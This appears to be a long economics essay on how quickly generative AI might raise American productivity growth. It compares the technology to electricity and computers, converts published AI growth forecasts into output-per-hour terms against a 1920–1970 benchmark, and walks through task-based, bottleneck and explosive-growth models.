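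The J-curve describes when gains appear in the statistics. How long they continue depends on the kind of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope.

Light bulbs raise output per hour as they spread from one workplace to the next. Once every workplace has them, output per hour stays higher, but they no longer add to its growth. Driverless vehicles could work the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that cutting the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million would raise output per hour by 1.7 per cent. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points a year to growth, but only for those ten years.

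The dynamo, which generates electricity, is an example of a general-purpose technology. It keeps growth higher for longer because the inventions it prompts, such as new factory layouts, spread in overlapping waves while the dynamo itself keeps improving.

The microscope makes research more efficient, so economists call it an invention in the method of invention. If it makes every later discovery easier, growth can stay higher for as long as people do research with it.

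The categories overlap in practice. People built the first central power stations to meet demand for light bulbs, so even the bulb led to other inventions. The categories also show only how long a boost might last, so a technology in the most promising category could still have a small effect.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI could be both a dynamo and a microscope. The case for the dynamo is stronger. Firms have built many further products on the underlying models, including chatbots, programming assistants and agents that carry out a series of tasks without supervision. The core technology is also getting cheaper quickly. The cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 98 per cent between 2007, when a $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second),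 and 2024, when a $299 chip delivered 15.1. The cost of steam power in a Lancashire mill fell by 80 per cent over the 110 years from 1800 to 1910.

Their evidence for the microscope is more indirect. American patents related to AI have been about 50 per cent higher since 2019, but that rise came three years before ChatGPT, and patents on AI reflect research into AI more than research done with it. About 60 listed companies a quarter now mention AI alongside research to investors, which shows interest and perhaps use. Scientists also account for a much larger share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than of employment. None of these figures measures whether a researcher now discovers more in a year, as the microscope argument requires.

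Baily and colleagues also list reasons for caution. One is that the recent growth rate already includes gains from earlier digital technology, such as older forms of machine learning. If those gains are fading, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth.

### How fast AI has spread

AI reached users far faster than the great inventions did. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households. Personal computers took 20 years to reach most homes after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. The internet needed about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

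These comparisons favor AI in one respect. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every farm. People got access to chatbots quickly partly because forty years of earlier investment had already given them computers, phones and networks.

People may also have access to AI without using it often, or use it often without their firm changing how it works.

| | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup, third quarter of 2026) | 53% |
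| Access | US firms that use AI (Census Bureau, reported December 2026) | About 25% |
| Frequency | US employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup, third quarter of 2026) | 16% |
| Depth | Companies that see any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey, August 2026) | 37% |

The polling company Gallup (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53 per cent of employees use AI, but this includes someone who asked a chatbot three questions this year. Fewer than a third of them use it daily. Nine months earlier, 50 per cent used AI at all and 13 per cent used it daily, so overall use is now rising slowly and daily use is rising faster in proportion.

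About 17 per cent of firms used AI in March, according to the Census Bureau figure reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is now above 60 per cent. The consulting firm McKinsey found in late 2025 that 88 per cent of companies used AI. Baily and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two surveys to who answers them. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey hears mainly from large corporations. Together, the surveys suggest that large firms use AI much more than small ones.

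Depth is the hardest of the three to measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found no increase in the share of companies reporting any effect on profit, however small. Profit is also an imperfect sign of productivity. If every law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, competition may push down the price of contracts, so that clients gain while the firms' profits stay the same.

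Evidence from AI companies suggests that deeper use of AI depends on a firm's own records. Appel and colleagues looked at businesses that connect their software directly to Claude. These businesses delegated work to the model in 77 per cent of their uses, compared with about half of uses on the chat website. Cost did not seem to hold them back much, since the most common tasks were among the more expensive. The difficulty was giving the model the information it needed, which for some firms would mean costly work on their data and organisation. An insurer, for example, cannot delegate its claims to the model if half the policy details are in paper files. By this measure, much of American business has adopted AI without reorganising to make full use of it, like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its shafts and belts.

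### Whether AI can shorten the delay

Two of the three causes of delay seem not to apply to AI. The technology is improving quickly and its price is falling quickly, whereas both changes took most of a century with steam. The dispute is about the third cause, the time firms take to reorganise.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Redesigning a company is an open-ended task, so on their view AI's most impressive results are a poor guide to how much it can help with organisational change, the slowest step.

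Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives this argument some support. It shows that American firms more than five years old add little to national productivity growth on balance, because gains at some offset losses at others. If new technology spreads largely through young firms that take business from old ones, better AI will not help much until the young firms have grown. Baily and colleagues expect companies that were digital from the start to lead, and they list regulation, skill shortages and high costs as barriers for other companies.

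Appel and colleagues credit the opposing argument to the economist Anton Korinek. In the past, skilled workers had to work out how to use a new technology in each new setting. If AI can do that work, it can speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can already write the software that connects a firm's old systems, draft its new procedures and train its staff. In the worked example above, the firm took ten people away from customers for a year. If AI did most of their work and only two were needed, recorded output would fall by 2 per cent instead of 10, and the firm might finish in months.

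Korinek's argument holds for the parts of reorganisation that are writing and analysis. It is weaker where the delay comes from people who must agree to the change, such as regulators approving a medical device or managers giving up their departments. It is weaker still for physical equipment. AI could have drawn up the plan for a one-storey electric factory in an afternoon, but the owner would still have had to pay for the new building while the old one still worked.

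AI researchers have expected a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap roughly measures how long respondents thought deployment would take. It deserves little weight, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023 and because rewording such a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

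Researchers could get better evidence by measuring how long AI takes to raise productivity within firms. Computers took about seven years to have their full effect on a firm's productivity. If AI speeds up its own adoption, the delay should be much shorter, and shorter still for firms that start later with more capable models. If the delay depends on how fast organisations can change, it should stay near seven years however good the models become. Researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted at different times, since the best-managed firms tend to adopt first and would have done well anyway.

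The cost of reorganising is a second test. Firms used to spend several times as much on redesign and training as on the computer systems. If Korinek is right, that ratio should fall as AI does more of the redesign. A third test is the productivity gap between old and new firms in the same industry, which should narrow if AI can reorganise an established company and widen if it cannot.

At the old pace of seven years, firms that began rebuilding their work around AI agents in 2025 or 2026 would reach their full gains in about 2032 or 2033. Large gains at established firms by 2029 would be strong evidence that AI had shortened the delay.

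## Converting AI forecasts into the same units as the benchmark

If firms need until the 2030s to reorganise around AI, productivity statistics will settle little before then, and people will have to rely on forecasts. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds published estimates of AI's addition to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but part comes from mixing units. Some forecasters give the size of the economy in a future year rather than a growth rate, and some count all growth rather than only what AI adds. The benchmark for 1920 to 1970 is total growth in output per hour, which was 2.82 per cent a year, so a fair comparison means converting each forecast into that measure.

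### From levels to yearly rates

Moll and Imas recommend asking first how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate:

*yearly growth = (future level ÷ present level)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1*

If people become twice as rich in 15 years, growth averages 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would predict much slower growth if they thought about income levels before growth rates.

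Growth can also end a period well above its average for that period. If growth rose steadily from 2 per cent today, it would have to reach about 7.5 per cent in the fifteenth year for the economy to double by then. A forecast for a single year late in a boom will therefore be much higher than a forecast of the average, even if both describe the same boom.

The same formula works for small effects. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will make American GDP and productivity 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 than they would be without it, which adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. The yearly boost peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades, leaving productivity 3.7 per cent higher by 2075. For comparison, output per hour in 1970 was about 80 per cent higher than if it had grown since 1920 at its post-1970 pace. Arnon's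 estimate leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research, so it excludes much of what made electricity important.

### From GDP to output per hour

The next step is to subtract the growth in hours:

*growth in output per hour ≈ growth in GDP − growth in total hours worked*

From 1920 to 1970, output grew by 3.71 per cent a year and hours worked by 0.89 per cent, so output per hour grew by 2.82 per cent. Hours will probably grow much more slowly in the coming decades. *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that population growth will fall from 0.47 per cent a year in 2026 to 0.08 per cent in 2056, and that the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work will fall from 64.5 to 62.2 per cent. If hours per worker stay the same, total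 hours would grow by about 0.3 per cent a year over the next decade and hardly at all by the 2050s.

The group expects GDP to grow by 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036, so output per hour would grow by about 1.5 per cent a year. This rate is close to the average for 1970 to 2014 and can serve as a baseline for forecasts that give only AI's contribution.

### Extra growth and total growth

In the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries with many AI-exposed industries, such as the United States. The size of the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. Adding the baseline of 1.5 per cent gives total growth of 1.9 to 2.8 per cent, which can be compared directly with the benchmark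 of 2.82 per cent. The top of the range almost matches it.

If the baseline forecast of 1.8 per cent GDP growth already includes some gains from AI, adding the OECD estimate counts them twice. The error is probably no more than 0.2 percentage points if AI's effect is as small as Arnon thinks.

Forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP) need to be scaled up to give growth in output per hour, because higher TFP also leads firms to invest more, which raises output per hour further. According to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to account for this. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 0.15 percentage points a year of growth in output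 per hour, the same as Arnon's estimate.

Cunningham lists 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025 in a column headed "annual excess growth", but the column mixes several quantities. One entry, of 18 per cent, is the total growth rate reached in a scenario, so the extra growth is about 16 points. Another, of 30 per cent, is world economic growth in GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect the United States to grow that fast over the next ten years. The Bank for International Settlements' entry is based on an assumption that AI would add 1.5 points to productivity growth, a number the bank took partly from a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate. That estimate is also in the list, so the two entries are not independent evidence.

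Other forecasts, such as RAND's simulation study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compare an economy that uses autonomous AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool. Annual GDP growth is 3.8 percentage points higher with agents on average, and 2.6 points higher in the median simulation. RAND also reports that agents make the economy nearly four times larger by 2045. An extra 3.8 points a year for twenty years would only double it, so a few simulations with explosive growth probably pull up the larger figure. The median is safer to compare with history, but it is still a gap between two possible futures, so it cannot be added to the baseline of 1.5 per cent.

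### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful survey so far. Most of the team work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

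Participants first forecast GDP growth and other figures for the United States given everything they believed about the future. They then repeated the forecasts under each of three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. Participants also estimated the probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave slow progress 39 per cent, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent.

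The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, with the company staff and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
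| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists forecast GDP growth of 3.5 per cent a year for the late 2040s, which is slower than GDP grew from 1920 to 1970. But if hours are flat by then, output per hour would also grow by 3.5 per cent a year, well above the benchmark of 2.82 per cent. The same economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. With population growing by about 0.2 per cent a year, hours would shrink by about 0.2 per cent a year and output per hour would grow by about 3.7 per cent, quadrupling in 38 years instead of fifty. Their median TFP forecast of 2.5 per cent a year, multiplied by 1.5, implies almost the same growth in output per hour. That TFP forecast is also well above the 1920–1970 average of about 1.9 per cent.

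The conversion also makes the main forecast look less ordinary. GDP growth of 2.5 per cent is close to what Americans are used to, and Karger and colleagues describe the economists' forecasts as near historical trends. But the economists expect participation to fall to 58.3 per cent by 2050, even without rapid progress. Hours would then be roughly flat in the late 2040s, and output per hour would grow by about 2.5 per cent, far above its 1970–2014 average. Multiplying their TFP forecast of 1.5 per cent by 1.5 gives slightly less, about 2.3 per cent. By either method, the typical economist in the survey expects productivity growth in the late 2040s to be close to that of the computer boom.

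Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the same AI capabilities within each scenario, but forecasts still varied widely. The researchers concluded that most of the disagreement about the long run concerns what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Forecasts also differed more within groups than between them. Individual economists were unsure too. Given rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent for GDP growth in the late 2040s, with a one-in-five chance that growth would fall outside it.

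In their written reasons, economists who expected little change most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the fifth of participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure after such large changes.

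Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region barely changed the growth forecasts. The scenario probabilities will probably go out of date sooner than the forecasts within each scenario, because the survey closed in February 2026 and AI has kept improving quickly. Readers who now put the chance of rapid progress above 14 per cent can give more weight to the rapid-progress columns.

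### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a model of the American economy up to 2030 produced for the AI company Anthropic. They calculated results under three sets of assumptions about how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it replaces them, but attached no probabilities to these scenarios.

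| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the previous year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are changes in the logarithm of GDP, which are almost the same as ordinary percentages when growth is slow. The gap widens as growth speeds up, and a logarithmic rate of 15.4 per cent equals an ordinary rate of 16.6 per cent, the rate at which Moll and Imas's economy grows tenfold in 15 years. Ten years at 15.4 per cent would multiply GDP by about 4.2 if the rate is treated as an ordinary percentage and by about 4.7 if it is treated as logarithmic. Output per hour rose fourfold in the fifty years from 1920 to 1970.

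But 15.4 per cent is the rate for a single year, and Korinek and colleagues end their forecast in 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40 per cent, an average of about 10 per cent a year. The unemployment rate triples, so about 7 per cent fewer people have jobs even though the labour force grows slightly. Output per worker therefore rises by about half in three and a half years, a gain that would take about 15 years at the 1920–1970 pace.

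In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, because nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Median income could therefore grow more slowly than it did in the twentieth century, even while output per hour grew several times faster than it did then.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about which tasks AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They fed each person's answers into the model, and the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 per cent in the year to 2030. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public's median forecast of growth for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 per cent. The periods differ, and a five-year average will be lower than growth in the last year of a boom. Still, the gap suggests that, if the model is right, people's expectations about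 AI are inconsistent with their expectations about economic growth. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model saw its extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought its modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

### Forecasts below, near and above the benchmark

The last column of the table converts each forecast into growth in output per hour. It adds the baseline of 1.5 per cent to forecasts of AI's contribution, and subtracts about 0.3 points from forecasts of GDP growth over the next 15 years to remove growth in hours worked. "Near" means within half a point of 2.82 per cent.

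| Forecast | Published | Period | What the forecaster gave | Output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below** | | | | |
| Congressional Budget Office | February 2026 | Next decade | +0.1 points of TFP growth | About 1.7 |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton | September 2025 | To 2035 | Productivity 1.5% higher | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic, modest | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | GDP growth of 2.4% | About 2.1 |
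| **Below to near** | | | | |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD | 2025 | Ten years | +0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth | 1.9–2.8 |
| **Near** | | | | |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | March 2026 | 2045–49 | GDP growth of 2.5% | About 2.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | +1.5 points of labour productivity growth | About 3.0 |
| **Above** | | | | |
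| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | March 2026 | 2045–49 | GDP growth of 3.5% | About 3.7 |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Next 10–15 years | GDP growth of 4–5% as a reasonable baseline | 3.7–4.7 |
| Anthropic, substantial | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | GDP growth of 5.4% | Just over 5 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2026 | Not specified | GDP growth of 10–15% | About 10–15 |
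| Anthropic, extreme | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | GDP growth of 15.4% | More than 16 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | The decade ahead | Growth of 30% or more | About 30 |

The low forecasts are similar partly because they share a method. Arnon and the OECD team both adapted a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate is lower than either of theirs. The double-digit forecasts come mostly from people who work or have worked at AI companies. They know the technology well, but they have a financial interest in high expectations. Moll and Imas also suspect that some of them extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

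Even growth above the benchmark would have to last for years to match the total gain of the great inventions. If output per hour grew by 4.2 per cent a year, the middle of Moll and Imas's converted range, it would rise by about 85 per cent in 15 years and quadruple in about 34, matching the total gain of 1920 to 1970. At Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent, it would quadruple in 10 to 15 years, which is as long as the computer boom lasted or a few years longer.

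### Ranking AI on the Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, a well-known way to compare AI with electricity, ranks technologies by their effect on society and has no units to convert. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

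The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel where AI will rank by 2040. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. On average, experts put the chance of level 8 at 35 per cent, level 9 at 24 per cent and level 10 at 11 per cent, which adds up to a 70 per cent chance that AI will rank at least as high as electricity. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, and the public expected AI to rank lower.

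Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 per cent. Most individuals moved by less than one level, and 11 per cent lowered their estimate by more than one level.

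These answers show that informed people have come to take AI more seriously, but the answers cannot be converted into a growth rate. The scale has no fixed distance between levels, so a rise of 0.2 in the average has no definite size. The scale also ranks effects by size, whether they are good or bad, so an AI disaster could rank high while making people poorer. In the same survey, only 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

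Level 8 is also a lower standard than the century of great inventions, because electricity was only one of Gordon's five clusters. Electricity added about one percentage point a year to American growth in its strongest decade. If AI did the same on top of the 1.5 per cent baseline, output per hour would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, which is still below the benchmark of 2.82 per cent.

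## Checking the assumptions behind a growth forecast

Growth forecasts differ widely even in the same units, though many of the economists behind them use similar models. They disagree about how much of the economy's work AI will do, how much cheaper it will make that work, and how much the remaining human work will limit output. Those with the highest forecasts usually also assume that AI will speed up research. Checking the numbers a forecaster chose for these assumptions usually shows why the forecast is small or huge.

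### Adding up the savings

Charles Hulten, the economist who tested Nordhaus's wage figures, showed in 1978 how savings on particular tasks add up across an economy. For small changes, Hulten's theorem comes to this:

*rise in TFP = affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on those tasks*

If bookkeeping costs a country 5 per cent of GDP and software makes it a fifth cheaper, TFP rises by 1 per cent.

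Daron Acemoglu used the theorem in 2024 to forecast what AI would add over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs:

1. AI could affect tasks that make up 20 per cent of GDP.
2. Using it would pay for 23 per cent of those tasks, so firms would use it on 4.6 per cent of the economy.
3. It would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 per cent. Labour is 53.5 per cent of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 14 per cent.
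4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu based his inputs on older AI systems. The 20 per cent comes from researchers' 2023 ratings of what language models could speed up, and the 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision. The 27 per cent is the average of two early experiments, in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the output of customer-support staff by 14 per cent. In both experiments, people used AI to help with short pieces of text. Firms now give AI agents whole jobs, such as writing and testing a program.

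Aghion and Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula. The last column of the table illustrates the assumptions that more capable models might justify. It keeps Aghion and Bunel's share of exposed tasks and assumes that firms use AI on 60 per cent of them and save half the labour cost. The bottom row multiplies the TFP gain by 1.5 to allow for extra investment and adds the baseline of 1.5 per cent.

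| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Part of that where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Growth in output per hour (% a year) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The same formula can put AI well below the 1920–1970 benchmark of 2.82 per cent a year or slightly above it, depending on the inputs. To match the benchmark for a decade, the share of tasks on which firms use AI, multiplied by the saving in labour costs, must be about 16 per cent. Using AI on 40 per cent of the economy's tasks and saving 40 per cent of labour costs on them would reach that figure. Acemoglu's inputs give 1.2 per cent. Nobody has yet measured savings of 40 per cent across close to that share of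 the economy.

Korinek and colleagues go further in their extreme scenario, where AI affects half of the economy's tasks, does 60 per cent of the work within them, and cuts the unit cost of that work by 55 per cent. TFP rises by 13.4 per cent in six years, an average of 2.1 percentage points a year. Their scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so a few years of ordinary growth before then could not have ruled out the extreme one.

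Hulten's theorem leaves out new products and faster research. It also treats the affected tasks' share of the economy as fixed, which is reasonable when costs fall by a tenth but misleading when they fall almost to zero.

### Bottlenecks and shrinking shares

Suppose a consultant writes one market report a day, which requires four hours of interviews and four hours of drafting. AI then speeds up the drafting, and the consultant spends the time saved on more interviews.

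| Speed of drafting | Hours per report | Reports per eight-hour day | Drafting's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 4.4 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Instant | 4 | 2 | 0% |

However fast AI makes drafting, output can at most double, because interviewing still takes half the original working day. Going from drafting 10 times as fast to 100 times as fast raises output by less than a tenth. The limit depends on how much of the original work AI doesn't speed up. If drafting had taken 90 per cent of the day, output could have risen up to tenfold.

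Most of the economy is less rigid than this. Clients might accept reports with more analysis and fewer interviews if analysis were cheap. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is 0, people use everything in fixed proportions, like the consultant. When σ is between 0 and 1, a good that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. At 1 its share stays the same, and above 1 its share grows.

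Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if a set of tasks becomes completely free. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, write s for those tasks' share of GDP beforehand. For σ below 1:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. By one estimate, pay for all mental work is roughly a third of GDP, or half of total labour income.

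| σ | Gain if software becomes free | Gain if all mental work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. Moving from the lower value to the higher one raises the estimated gain in output from free mental work from 19 to 50 per cent.

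The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything the displaced workers go on to produce. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent instead of 19. The lower figure is a better guide to the first years after a sudden change than to the long run.

The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from spending shares. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as it had in the 1970s. Yet by Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of business income spent on computers rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so cheap that businesses bought far more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find elasticities between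 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity for individual tasks must be lower still.

Diane Coyle's examples for the Bennett School of Public Policy fit the same pattern. In 1450 a monk took about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript, and within fifty years printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing is now only a small part of British GDP, as is electricity generation, though a scribe at the time might well have expected printing to drive the economy from then on. At σ = 0.5, even free electricity would raise British GDP only once, by about 2 per cent, which is electricity's present share. AI's share of spending is still rising, as the share of computers was in the 1990s, so it is too early to see it fall in the same way.

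Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that computing power has risen 100-million-fold since the early 1970s while American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. He finds the same trend back to 1870, a period that included the arrival of electricity, engines and antibiotics. But output per hour grew almost twice as fast from 1920 to 1970 as in the previous thirty years, so a set of technologies can raise growth for half a century without changing the 150-year trend.

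Growth continued despite the bottlenecks because people kept extending machines to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their TFP growth up to 2023. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, most of their evidence that machines improve faster than people disappears. Still, it is plausible that AI's progress on tasks it already does matters less to a growth forecast than the number of new tasks it takes over.

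### How growth could explode

In an ordinary economy, investment alone cannot keep growth going. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to run them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira that shows how automation weakens this limit:

*long-run growth in output per person = TFP growth ÷ (1 − share of tasks that machines do)*

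If TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and machines do a third of the tasks, output per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year, which is where the multiplier of 1.5 comes from. It grows by 2 per cent if machines do half the tasks, and by 10 per cent if they do nine-tenths. Higher output pays for more machines, and the more tasks machines do, the less a shortage of workers slows growth.

Zeira's model sets σ at 1, so spending on automated tasks never shrinks. It also implies that two centuries of automation should have steadily raised the growth rate, which hasn't happened. Aghion and colleagues therefore add Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP while slower ones expand. With that change, growth can stay steady even when machines do almost everything.

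The result is different if machines do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose, using Jones and Tonetti's proportions, that $250 of machines produce $100 a year, people invest $20 of that, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by $7.50, or 3 per cent. Today, 3 per cent more machines with the same workers would raise output by only about 1 per cent. If the machines needed no workers, output would rise by 3 per cent every year, even without inventions or population growth. If AI also doubled what each machine produced, investing the same share of output would give growth of 11 per cent, and growth would keep rising for as long as the machines kept improving.

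In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey models of this kind and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

Research can also speed itself up. New ideas raise output, higher output pays for more research, and if AI does the research, a shortage of scientists no longer limits it. Slides that Charles Jones presented at the Hoover Institution (2025) show that growth can explode if AI takes over every research task and, for example, each discovery makes the next one easier. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that discoveries get harder, and still find that growth can explode. In their model, this happens if an extra 1 per cent of output leads, through the ideas and machines it pays for, to more than 1 per cent of further output. They estimate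 0.95 per cent if automation continues at its historical pace across business, and 2.06 per cent if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

The first estimate gives growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, with incomes in 2060 13 per cent above their old trend. The second gives growth of more than 6 per cent by 2030 and nearly 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. It starts at 4.2 per cent growth in 2020, well above what the United States has achieved since.

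Once a model's equations predict infinite income, they no longer describe any real economy. Trammell and Korinek distinguish this outcome from a milder explosion, in which growth keeps speeding up but output never becomes infinite. The two could look much the same for the next few decades.

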